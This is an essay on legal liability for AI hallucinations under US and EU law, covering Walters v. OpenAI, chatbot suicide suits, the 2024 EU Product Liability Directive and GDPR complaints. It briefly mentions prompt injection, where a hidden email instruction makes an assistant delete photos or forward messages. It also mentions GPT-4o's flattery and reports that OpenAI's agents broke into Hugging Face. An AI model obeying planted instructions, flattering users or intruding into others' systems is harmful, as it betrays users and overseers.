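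Product liability covers harm to people and property. A lawyer who only lost money because a chatbot invented a precedent would usually need a different kind of claim, so an answer that causes physical injury is a better example. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. The chatbot gives twice the real figure, and the user takes that dose and suffers liver damage.

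### One wrong dose, three kinds of defect

A product has a manufacturing defect if it "departs from its intended design" (quoted in FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*). A typical case is a bottle with a crack that the others don't have. The maker is liable even if it took every possible care. If the chatbot gave the wrong dose because one server was running a damaged copy of the model, the user could claim a manufacturing defect. The maker could not defend itself by showing that an engineer could replace the copy in minutes.

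Normally, though, every user gets the same model. A maker that calls the wrong dose an inherent limit can argue that the chatbot was working as designed, much as Intel did about its processors. The user might reply that the product is the answer itself, and that a false answer departs from the accurate one the maker intended. This reply is weak, because the maker designed a system that produces probable text, and the system worked in the same way for the wrong dose as for the right ones. If a court did accept it, calling the failure inherent wouldn't help the maker, because a bottler has to pay when a cracked bottle explodes even if it can't avoid cracking one in a million.

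A claim of defective design is therefore more promising. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have "reduced or avoided" the foreseeable risks, and if omitting it made the product "not reasonably safe". Twerski and Henderson, who had drafted this rule for the Institute a decade earlier, reviewed the case law state by state in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009). They found that in the great majority of states, a design claim reaches a jury only if the plaintiff has plausible evidence of such an alternative.

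A known fix supplies that evidence. The maker could have had the chatbot look up every dose in a drug database before answering. The user would still have to show that the fix was worth its cost. The drafters modelled their rule on Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, under which a maker should take a precaution if

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the resulting reduction in the probability of injury, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose wrong doses injure ten users a year at an average cost of $200,000, and the database would prevent nine of those injuries, saving $1.8 million a year. The maker should have used the database if it cost $500,000, but if it cost $5 million, its absence would not make the chatbot defective.

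Calling the failure inherent does not necessarily defeat this claim, because the alternative only has to *reduce* the risk. Under the usual civil standard of proof, the user has to show that the alternative more likely than not would have avoided this particular error, even if it still makes others. Comparisons between models can help to show this. On OpenAI's SimpleQA test, an older model got 75% of the questions wrong and a newer one 26%, so the newer one must have avoided at least (75 − 26)/75, or about 65%, of the older one's errors. A 65% chance would meet the standard if nothing distinguished the user's error from the others. An alternative that avoided only a third of the errors would be an improvement, but it would not prove the user's case.

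An injured user faces two obstacles. Most American courts hold a seller only to what was available at the time of sale, so a user injured by an older model could not rely on a technique invented later. The alternative also has to be a version of the same product. Twerski and Henderson cite a 2008 New York case in which smokers argued that ordinary cigarettes were defective because light ones existed. The court dismissed the claim because light cigarettes were no substitute for regular ones. A chatbot's maker could likewise argue that a model that declines half of all questions is a different product. That argument would be much weaker if the alternative used a database of doses, which takes almost nothing away from the user.

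If the user can find no workable alternative design, the dispute moves to warnings. The Restatement's definition, quoted in the online law journal Jotwell, covers risks that "reasonable instructions or warnings" could have reduced. A warning generally does not excuse the maker for leaving in a danger that a reasonable design would have removed. If no such design exists, a warning may be all the maker can offer, and the argument is over its content. Users cannot tell which answers are wrong from a general notice that the chatbot makes mistakes. Twerski and Henderson want plaintiffs to propose a specific alternative warning, as plaintiffs already do for designs. Here it might be a line beside the answer with an instruction to check the dose on the packet.

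Some products fail so plainly at their purpose that courts infer a defect without requiring proof of an alternative design. Twerski and Henderson call these designs "self-defeating". Whether a hallucination qualifies depends on what the company sold the product to do, which is close to Emily Bender's point about mismatch. A company's advertising may therefore matter more than its engineering. A program marketed as a dose calculator defeats its purpose if it gives a dangerous dose, but the maker of a general chatbot can say that its product is meant to draft text for people to check.

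### Dangers that nobody can remove

American courts have dealt with inherently dangerous products for decades. Comment k to section 402A of the previous Restatement, from 1965, covers "unavoidably unsafe" products, which nobody can make safe for their ordinary use "in the present state of human knowledge". Its main example is the Pasteur rabies vaccine, which often had serious side effects but was justified because untreated rabies is fatal. Such a product is not defective if its risk is reasonable and its maker prepares it properly and gives proper warning. The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Comment k* (2002) reproduces the text.

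This standard is lower than the one any of the hallucination theorems would have to meet, because a maker has to prove only that nobody yet knows how to avoid the failure, not that no system ever could. The protection therefore weakens as research advances. The maker also has to show that the benefit justifies the risk, which is harder for a chatbot than for a rabies vaccine, because a user who wants to know a dose can read the packet instead.

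Judges can disagree about whether a particular product is "unavoidably unsafe." In *White v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc* (1988), the majority of Ohio's Supreme Court said that vaccines do not automatically qualify and that courts must decide case by case. Justice Douglas agreed, but dissented from the majority's conclusion that Wyeth's whooping-cough vaccine qualified.

Federal safety rules weigh a feature's usefulness against its danger. Companies must report certain defects in consumer products to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2019), whose regulations explain what counts as a defect. A knife's sharpness does not, because the knife would be useless without it and its usefulness outweighs the danger. But a kite made of electrically conductive material does have a design defect, even though the material also makes the kite beautiful. A maker must therefore show that a feature's benefit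 outweighs its danger, even when the same feature is responsible for both.

Another of the Commission's examples is closer to a hallucinating chatbot. A garage fan is advertised as switching on when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level, but it does not switch on. Even though nobody knows why, the fan is defective because people rely on it. A company that advertises a chatbot for medical questions would be in a similar position, and could not defend itself by saying that researchers don't fully understand hallucination. A company that sells the same model to Shane Orlick's marketing customers, who welcome invented content, could more plausibly argue that invention is part of how the product works, as sharpness is for a knife. The Commission applies these criteria only to its own statute, so a court in an injury case does not have to follow them.

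The remaining possibility is that the product should not be on sale. Under comment e to section 2 of the 1998 Restatement, a court could call a design defective even if no safer version were possible, provided the design is "manifestly unreasonable" because it is so dangerous and has so little use. Twerski and Henderson included the comment reluctantly, under pressure from critics. They think banning whole categories of products is a job for legislatures, and point out that removing the alcohol from alcoholic drinks would also remove the reason people buy them. As of 2009 they knew of no court that had used comment e to condemn a category. One judge, in the minority, had wanted to apply it to bullets that opened into sharp claws on impact, and Iowa's Supreme Court had refused to apply it to a trampoline. General chatbots are even less likely candidates because they have many uses. A narrower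 product might be at more risk, such as a chatbot that recommends doses for infants without access to reliable data.

### What a later repair can prove

AI companies update their models constantly, so the maker may well have fixed the failure before trial. The plaintiff will want to show the jury the repair as evidence that the earlier version was defective. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally forbids this in federal courts, and many states have similar rules. The official notes give two reasons for the rule. A repair is not an admission, since people also make improvements after accidents that were nobody's fault. More importantly, makers might put off repairs if plaintiffs could use them in court.

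The rule has an exception. If the maker disputes that a precaution was feasible, the court may admit the later repair to show that it was. The notes cite a 1961 case in which the court admitted Boeing's later redesign of an alternator shaft as evidence of feasibility. A maker that defends a failure as "inherent" by telling the jury that no fix exists therefore risks having a later release that contains a fix admitted as evidence. It can keep that release out by conceding that a fix was feasible and arguing that it was too costly or made the product too much less useful.

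The rule also covers only measures taken after the plaintiff's injury. If a company released a safer model in March and kept selling the old one, a customer injured by the old one in April could use the March release as evidence. Federal appeals courts have mostly held that the rule does not cover measures taken by other companies, so a competitor's more reliable chatbot could serve as the reasonable alternative design.

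### Walters v. OpenAI

A Georgia court heard many of these arguments in a libel case. On May 3, 2023, journalist Frederick Riehl was looking into a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already had the complaint. He pasted parts of it into ChatGPT, which summarised them correctly.

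Riehl then began a new chat and gave ChatGPT only a link to the complaint. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), ChatGPT first replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. Riehl entered the link again, and this time ChatGPT produced a summary about a treasurer who had embezzled the foundation's money. When he repeated the request, it named the treasurer as Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host. Walters was a friend of Riehl's and had never been the foundation's treasurer. ChatGPT then invented the full text of a complaint, with a case number that belonged to an unrelated lawsuit.

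Riehl called the head of the foundation, who told him the story was made up, and Riehl never published it. The next day he and Walters typed in the same prompts and could not reproduce the error. Walters sued OpenAI for libel a month later.

Riehl had seen several warnings. A line below the text box stated that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The terms of use included an instruction to check the output, and a notice at log-in, which OpenAI quoted in an earlier filing, mentioned "misleading or incorrect information". He was using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had little information about events after 2021, and he had previously received answers that he called "flat-out fictional".

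Judge Tracie Cason ended Walters's case against OpenAI without a trial on May 19, 2025. Loeb & Loeb's law firm summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), lists three grounds for the ruling, which concern the meaning of the statement, OpenAI's fault and Walters's losses.

Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as "actual facts". She relied on the warnings, on ChatGPT's reply that it could not open the link, and on Riehl's admission that he knew the summary was false. This ground alone would have been enough, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. It is open to question, though, because a judge who decides a case without a trial has to view the facts in the light most favourable to the losing side. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*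 (Walters, 2025) quotes Riehl's testimony that the output was "very convincing" and that he had begun to suspect his friend. A jury might have found that Riehl believed the output for an hour or so.

Walters had to prove at least negligence. His lawyer argued at the hearing that "a prudent man would take care not to unleash a system on the public" if it made up false statements about people, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*. Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Treating that knowledge as negligence "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence", because a developer would be liable for every false output however careful it had been. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently.

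Cason also classed Walters as a public figure, at least on gun rights, so Walters had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. Walters argued that OpenAI had admitted in its warnings that it was spreading falsehoods, and compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but…". Cason agreed with OpenAI, which argued that the warnings showed care and that nobody at the company had known about this output.

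Walters had testified that the output did him no harm. He had not asked for a retraction, which Georgia requires before a plaintiff can seek punitive damages.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman says he thinks the claim was so weak that the ruling offers limited guidance. He also finds it hard to judge OpenAI by industry standards, because a company of its size largely sets those standards and will nearly always meet them. In 2026, the media-law blog Inforrm questioned whether disclaimers would remain effective as people come to trust AI more. They may not, since the warnings worked against Walters because Riehl was an experienced user who had the real complaint in front of him. A stranger with no way to check might reasonably have believed the story.

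### "Nearly impossible" and "not inevitable"

OpenAI's defence on fault relied heavily on a report by its expert, the computer scientist Christopher Jules White. White wrote that it was "nearly impossible to predict and prevent every possible way" a language model might make this kind of error. He said that all the major models hallucinated and that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to reduce the problem. He also thought that checking facts in real time was not technically feasible, and that trying to do so would undercut the models' main benefit, which is producing new text within seconds. The lawyer Yaron Dori notes that the court also cited expert evidence that attributed the error to Riehl's prompting and his decision to ignore ChatGPT's warnings. Walters did not call an expert to contradict any of this.

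OpenAI filed its brief in November 2024. Ten months later, it told the public that hallucinations were not inevitable, because a model can abstain. That appears to contradict the brief, and a future plaintiff will probably quote both.

Taken literally, White's statement and OpenAI's later one are compatible. White was describing products on the market in 2023 and 2024, in particular the model that Riehl used, while OpenAI was describing what is possible in principle. Abstention also does not require developers to predict every possible error, because a model that declines to answer whenever it is unsure avoids errors they never thought of.

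That last point is a problem for the defence, however. White's evidence addressed whether OpenAI could have prevented *every* error, but in a design-defect case the court would ask whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented *this* one. ChatGPT had correctly declined Riehl's first request, one second after he made it, and went wrong only when he repeated the link. OpenAI could have added a few lines of ordinary software to display a fixed refusal whenever a user supplied a link and the model had no internet access. Nobody would have lost a useful answer, because the model couldn't read the page anyway. This patch would have addressed only one type of hallucination, but it would probably have spared Walters, and it didn't depend on any research from 2025.

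Walters made no such argument and relied instead on Sam Altman's June 2023 forecast that hallucination would be much less of a problem within two years. He also quoted Altman as saying he trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". OpenAI admitted that Altman had made both statements, but the forecast did not show that a fix was available in May 2023, and Altman's distrust added little to the warnings OpenAI had already given. The case therefore shows only that courts may accept hallucination as an inherent limit when the plaintiff offers no evidence of a fix.

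### Suits that plead a design choice

Two days after Cason's ruling, a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia's product-liability case against Character Technologies go ahead. The company makes Character.AI, an app on which users talk to artificial characters. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, began using it soon after he turned 14 and later died by suicide. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Garcia argued that the app was defectively designed and inherently dangerous to users, and the company replied that software is not a product because it is not a tangible good.

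Judge Anne Conway rejected that reply in part. She treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in its design, but not for claims that arose from "ideas or expressions within the app", as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) adds that she dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed others, including wrongful death. She was ruling on whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, so she did not decide whether the app was defective. The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury had decided that question.

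Garcia's complaint presented the failure as a set of choices, alleging that the company had designed the app to pass its characters off as real people. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Garcia (2025) also objected to a memory feature that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". A company can change features like these, or leave them out for children, without solving any scientific problem. Pleading the case this way gives the plaintiff an alternative design to point to and makes it hard for the maker to argue that the harm came from an inherent limit of language models.

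The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, took a similar approach when they sued OpenAI in California that August. They claimed defective design, failure to warn and negligence, and blamed features of GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI had criticised for flattery a few months earlier. On the day they sued, OpenAI said in a statement that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training degraded. A plaintiff can present this known limit as a design choice by asking why the product allowed such long conversations, or why it did not hand them over to a person.

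A hallucinated dose would fit Conway's distinction less easily, because the harm comes from what the answer states. In a similar case in 1991, a federal appeals court in California held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not strictly liable to two people who became seriously ill after relying on it, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A plaintiff harmed by a wrong dose would want to compare the chatbot to a chart and argue that the defect was the missing database check rather than the wording of the answer.

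Legislators have begun to settle some of these points. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame someone else's carelessness. It can also still argue that no reasonable precaution would have prevented the failure, which is the most important version of the "inherent" defence. The law might not have helped Walters even if he had sued in California, because he would still have had to prove fault. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let people sue their makers under federal law. That would end the argument over whether software can be defective.

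### Who pays for errors that care cannot prevent

Cason treated strict liability as an obviously wrong result, but some legal scholars would apply it to this kind of risk. In *Generic Product Risks*, Joseph Page argued for strict liability where the danger comes from a product's design or nature, and criticised comment k as too ambiguous to be much help. Applied to chatbots, the argument is that a maker is liable for negligence only if it was careless, so if some errors remain however careful it is, the victims bear the losses while the maker keeps the revenue. On this view, the case for making the company pay gets stronger the more inherent the failure is.

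Developers could still sell language models under strict liability. Cason objected that a developer could not operate one "without facing liability" for its mistakes, but companies can face liability and stay in business by buying insurance and raising prices.

Twerski and Henderson doubt that this would work. They argue that if makers had to pay for all the harm their products caused, users would have so little reason to be careful that nobody could insure against the losses. Comment k reflects a further worry that makers might withdraw products whose benefits exceed their dangers. A standard economic model of accidents shows that both objections depend on the details of the rule. John Prather Brown published an early version in 1973, and Steven Shavell developed it in 1980. In the model, the injurer and the victim can each spend money on care, and the best rule minimises the total cost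 of care and accidents.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and each error that the user misses costs $100. The developer can cut the errors to five by spending $200. The user can catch 80% of whatever errors there are by spending $300 on checking. If neither does anything, the errors cost $2,000. If only the developer acts, the total is $200 + $500 = $700. If only the user acts, it is $300 + $400 = $700. If both act, one error slips through, and the total is $200 + $300 + $100 = $600, which is the lowest. The results under different rules are:

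| Rule | Developer improves the model | User checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer never pays | No | Yes | $700 |
| Developer always pays | Yes | No | $700 |
| Developer pays if it did not improve the model | Yes | Yes | $600 |
| Developer pays unless the user did not check | Yes | Yes | $600 |

The first row is the case where customers cannot tell a better model from a worse one, so the developer gains nothing by improving it. In the second, users stop checking because someone else will pay, which is what worries Twerski and Henderson. The third is negligence, and the fourth is strict liability with a defence against careless users. The third and fourth rules lead both developers and users to take care, so the worry about careless users counts against the second rule but not the fourth. The *Walters* decision has elements of the third. AEI, a Washington think tank, attributes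 the result, apart from the problem with damages, to warnings and fault standards. The warnings leave the user to check, and the fault standard is supposed to keep the developer careful. But the fault standard can do so only if courts find out what a careful developer would have done, and the court in *Walters* was not given that information.

The user bears the last $100, the residual risk, under negligence, while the developer bears it under strict liability with a defence. This affects whether the developer offers the product for a particular use. Suppose the 1,000 answers would earn the developer $80 after its other costs. Under negligence it would sell them, even if they were worth no more than $80 to anyone. Under strict liability it would not, because it would have to pay out $100. Courts have been unwilling to decide which products should leave the market, and strict liability would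 let the developer decide while counting the harm among its costs. The objection about useful products also has force here. If the answers were worth $150 to society but the developer could earn only $80 of that, it would withdraw them even though their value exceeded the harm.

The model gives less support to negligence in Walters's situation. He was neither the developer nor the user, and he could not have checked an answer that appeared on Riehl's screen. Users have less reason to look for errors that would not harm them, although Riehl could have faced a libel suit if he had published the story. The argument that victims should take more care is reasonable when the victims relied on a chatbot, but not when the chatbot made false statements about them.

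## European law: unavoidable is not the same as undiscoverable

Walters lost partly because he could not show what a careful developer would have done differently. A European injured by a defective AI product will not have to show that, because *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires makers to compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the makers were careful. The directive counts software as a product.

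A maker can use the development risk defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The defence does not cover defects that people know about but cannot remove. Chatbot makers warn users on screen about hallucination, so proving that hallucination is an inherent limit would probably not give them this defence.

### When the new rules apply

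The directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 8, 2026. It binds governments, which must write its rules into national law by December 9. If a country misses that deadline, a person injured there generally cannot sue a company under the directive alone. Courts would instead apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive where the wording allows.

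Lawyers disagreed about whether a directive from 1985 covered software, but it still governs products that were already on sale. A chatbot launched in 2024 therefore stays under the old rules unless its maker substantially modifies it. An update can count as a substantial modification if it changes what the product does in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and makes the product more dangerous. A routine repair would not qualify, but replacing the underlying model might.

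The recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which explain its articles and guide courts in interpreting them, class AI systems as products even if a company runs them on its own servers. They also exclude information from that category, so a maker could argue that a wrong dose given by its AI system is information and not a product. The European Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in 2021 about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

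That argument is weaker for a chatbot. The recital's examples of information are media files, e-books and source code, which people create in advance, whereas a chatbot generates dosage information as it runs. The recital also says that software can cause damage "through its execution". Courts will have to settle the point.

### What counts as a defect

Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is "entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, given the product's design, presentation, foreseeable use and intended users. The article does not require the injured person to propose a safer design, as most American states do.

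Warnings protect a maker less than they did in Georgia. According to the recitals, a maker cannot make an otherwise defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong with it. Nor can it exclude its liability in the terms of use. A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

Under Article 7(3), a court may not find a product defective for the "sole reason" that a better version exists or appears later. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, flattered users less often than GPT-4o, but that alone would not make GPT-4o defective. The word "sole" still lets a user cite the newer version alongside other evidence, such as internal test results that showed the fault before launch.

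The user has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 makes this easier. A court presumes a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A dose 50 times too high might qualify, but one that is slightly too high looks much like a correct answer.

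A further presumption applies to complex products. If proof would be excessively difficult even after the maker has disclosed its evidence, the user needs to show only that a defect is likely. The recitals mention machine learning here, and do not require the user to explain how an AI system works. Under this rule, the user also doesn't have to identify the faulty line in a language model, which even its developers cannot do. The maker can still rebut any of these presumptions.

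### What nobody could have discovered

To use the development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e), the maker has to prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Comment k, the American rule on unavoidably unsafe products, depends instead on whether anyone knew how to make the product safe. A well-understood danger with no remedy can therefore satisfy comment k and still fail the European test.

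The defence dates from the 1985 directive, so courts have already interpreted it. In 1995 the European Commission sued the United Kingdom over the British version of the defence, which protected a maker if producers of similar goods could not have been "expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission argued that this turned strict liability into negligence, because a maker could escape liability by showing that it had taken its industry's usual precautions.

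The Commission lost because it could not point to any British judgment that had read the law that way. But in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice set a demanding test. The maker is presumed to know the most advanced research, provided it was accessible, whatever the maker's own staff had read and whatever its competitors usually do. The developer of a health chatbot could not defend itself by saying that it had missed the literature on hallucination, but it might have a defence if the only evidence of a new kind of fault was in a rival's unpublished tests.

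A German case about airbags comes closer to a known failure that is hard to fix. In April 2003 two side airbags went off in a BMW 330d. The driver said he had hit a pothole or swerved onto the unpaved verge, and that the airbags had injured an artery in his neck, which led to a stroke. A lower court rejected his claim. It found that heavy knocks to the car's underside had caused vibrations much like those of a crash, so the airbags had worked as designed. It also found that the state of the art offered no way to prevent them from going off in such cases.

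BMW already knew about the problem. In 1999 it had recalled an earlier model after similar misfires in Mexico and the United States and installed new software. It changed the software again for later cars, including this one. The lower court thought BMW could reasonably believe it had removed the risk.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), overturned that decision. In *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009), the BGH held that the question was whether anyone could have known about the design's general risk, not the particular fault in this car. BMW had known about that risk since the recall, and its mistaken belief that it had fixed the danger did not give it the defence. The BGH sent the case back for further findings without deciding whether BMW had to pay.

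The ruling is bad for AI developers whether they call a failure a fixable bug or an inherent limit. If a developer wrongly claims that its new model no longer invents doses, it is in BMW's position. If it says instead that nobody can stop a model from inventing doses, it has admitted that it knew about the general risk, and arguing that nobody could have predicted the particular wrong answer would not help.

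The defence still has some use for kinds of failure that are new to science. A company that sold an image classifier in 2012, a year before Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, might have been able to rely on it. The defence would not help a company whose server was running a damaged copy of a model, at least in Germany, because the BGH limited it to design defects in *Haftung für fehlerhafte Produkte* (1995), a case about mineral-water bottles.

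For products that makers keep updating, the new directive also affects *when* the defect must be undiscoverable. The article refers to knowledge at the time of sale "or" while the maker controlled the product, which could let a maker choose the more convenient date. The corresponding recital mentions only the period of control. If courts follow the recital, a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers will have to keep up with the research for as long as it offers the service.

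Member states can also remove the defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so under the old directive, and the European Union lets states keep such rules if they notify the Commission by December 9, 2026. A state can introduce new exclusions of the defence only for specific categories of product and for reasons of public interest. A government could use this power to make developers of medical chatbots liable even for faults that nobody could have discovered.

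### The argument from low expectations

The publicity that defeats the development risk defence might still help a maker under Article 7. If everyone knows that chatbots invent facts, perhaps nobody is entitled to expect one that doesn't, and a maker could again compare its product to a sharp knife.

German case law gives this argument some support. In the airbag case, the BGH required a maker to take only precautions that were technically possible and reasonable, and a safer design counted only if it was ready for mass production. If a risk is unavoidable, the court weighs it against the product's benefits to decide whether the maker may sell the product. If the maker may sell it, it generally has to warn users about dangers they don't already know. The maker of a general chatbot could argue that no fix is ready, the benefits are large and it has warned everyone. In Germany, at least, calling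 a failure inherent may therefore help a maker more in arguing that the product has no defect than in establishing a defence.

The BGH did not, however, accept industry practice as the measure of what was possible. An expert had said that carmakers could fit ultrasonic sensors around the car to confirm a collision, and the BGH held that the lower court was wrong to dismiss the idea as costly and not state of the art without looking into it further. The BGH also expects makers to do more when lives are at risk. If a maker persuades the court that a danger is unavoidable, the court may then consider whether the product should be on sale.

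The wording of the new directive is even less favourable to makers. What people are "entitled" to expect depends on what they may fairly demand, and low actual expectations do not settle that. The knife is also a poor comparison, because its owner can see the danger. As in the United States, a maker that advertises its product for medical questions is in a much weaker position than the maker of a general chatbot.

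### An invented dose, with and without a possible update

Suppose that in January 2027 a company launches a phone app that answers questions about medicines, using a language model from a larger developer. In May the app invents a maximum daily dose for a painkiller, and a user who takes that dose suffers liver damage. The company is the manufacturer because it sells the app under its own name. The user could also sue the model's developer if the model itself was defective.

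To establish a defect, the user can point to how the company advertised the app, ask the court to order disclosure of the company's test results and, if the evidence is too technical, rely on the presumption for complex products. The user must then link the defect to the injury, but a court presumes that link if the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes, such as liver damage if the painkiller was paracetamol.

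In one version of the case, the company finished an update in March that checked every dose against a drug database, but had not released it by May. Under Article 7(3), the user cannot win just by pointing to the update. However, the update is good evidence that the company had a workable fix and knew about invented doses, and that knowledge would rule out the development risk defence.

The company might instead argue that the app had no defect in January and developed one later. Makers of ordinary goods can use that defence, but Article 11(2) removes it when the defect is due to software, or to the lack of a necessary safety update, within the maker's control. A maker has control as long as it can supply updates. According to the recitals, the directive does not oblige anyone to supply them, so a company may leave an app unrepaired, but it must compensate anyone hurt as a result. If the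 company had released the update in March and the user had carelessly failed to install it, the court could reduce or refuse compensation.

Now suppose that no update could have prevented the error. The user can no longer point to a missing update, but the claim does not require one. It depends on the safety that people may expect, and Article 11(2) only removes one of a maker's defences. The development risk defence fails because invented doses are a known danger. The company can still argue that people have low expectations of the app's safety, but that argument is weak for an app sold to answer questions about medicines. The user's claim is therefore nearly as strong as in the first version.

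The company would also find it hard to prove that no update could have helped, because it could have sent one that made the app refuse every question about doses. That update would have defeated much of the app's purpose, so hallucination might still count as an inherent limit of apps that give doses. But Article 11(2) covers updates "necessary to maintain safety", with no exception for those that make a product less useful.

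### Losses outside the directive

Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for work and to data used professionally. The recitals rule out claims for purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination, and Article 6 does not list harm to reputation. Neither Walters nor a lawyer who loses a client over an invented precedent would therefore receive compensation.

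Many of the losses that chatbots cause are of this kind. Heute's *Klaus vertraute auf ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 60-year-old Dane who reportedly stopped paying rent on ChatGPT's advice, became homeless and is suing OpenAI. He would need a legal basis other than the new directive to claim for lost money or a lost home. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

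The directive's list of losses produces odd results for prompt injection. If a hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant delete a user's family photographs, the user can claim the cost of recovering them, provided the assistant was defective. The maker cannot reduce its liability by blaming the attacker. If the instruction instead makes the assistant forward the user's last ten messages to a stranger, the directive does not apply, because no data was destroyed. The user would have to rely on data protection law instead.

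### False statements about named people

Data protection law may also help people in Walters's position. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is wrong. A person can complain to a regulator under the GDPR without showing physical or financial harm.

The privacy group noyb has used this rule against OpenAI twice. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure, later revealed to be its founder, Max Schrems. ChatGPT had given a false date of birth for him. Fortune (2024) reported that, according to the complaint, Schrems asked OpenAI to stop this and OpenAI said it was impossible. OpenAI could not guarantee a correct answer, since no model can infer a birthday, but a filter that blocked answers about Schrems's birthday would have been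 an adequate patch.

The other complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had produced a false story that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third, mixed with real details of his life. After an update, ChatGPT began searching the internet and its answers no longer described him as a murderer, but Dawn (2025) reported noyb's view that the false information was still in the system. This view is doubtful if the model invented the story, because there may be no stored record to delete, only a tendency to produce such stories. noyb wants the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust its model to "eliminate inaccurate results". Taken literally, the second demand would require a general fix for inaccurate output, which no developer has.

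A joint taskforce of Europe's data protection authorities reported on ChatGPT in May 2024. It said that technical impossibility does not excuse a failure to comply with the GDPR. It thought OpenAI's warnings helped users avoid misunderstandings but were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024). The law firm William Fry notes that the taskforce called these "preliminary views". They covered investigations up to February 2024 and were not a ruling against OpenAI.

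On a strict reading, the taskforce's position would make it unlawful to offer any chatbot that discusses real people, because every such chatbot will sometimes get facts about them wrong. The GDPR's reference to "reasonable" steps allows a milder reading, under which a developer must block a false statement once somebody reports it and reduce its overall error rate as far as it can. The regulators have not yet chosen between these readings in noyb's cases. The Austrian authority passed the first complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment, and 19 months after filing, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending. The Irish regulator also took the lead on Holmen's complaint, which was undecided in late November 2026.

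OpenAI may have a more basic objection, that an invented statement about someone is not personal data at all. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) calls hallucination an inherent feature and not a "bug", but suggests that whether an invented statement is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The *Walters* ruling depended partly on a similar distinction, but Holmen is in a stronger position than Walters because the true details made the false ones more believable.

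### The dispute over new liability rules

People with financial losses can still sue under national law, but they usually have to prove fault. The Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made this easier, and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the European Parliament argued over the withdrawal on October 22, 2026.

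Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay if it explodes in someone's house. She wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer, and Sam Altman has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

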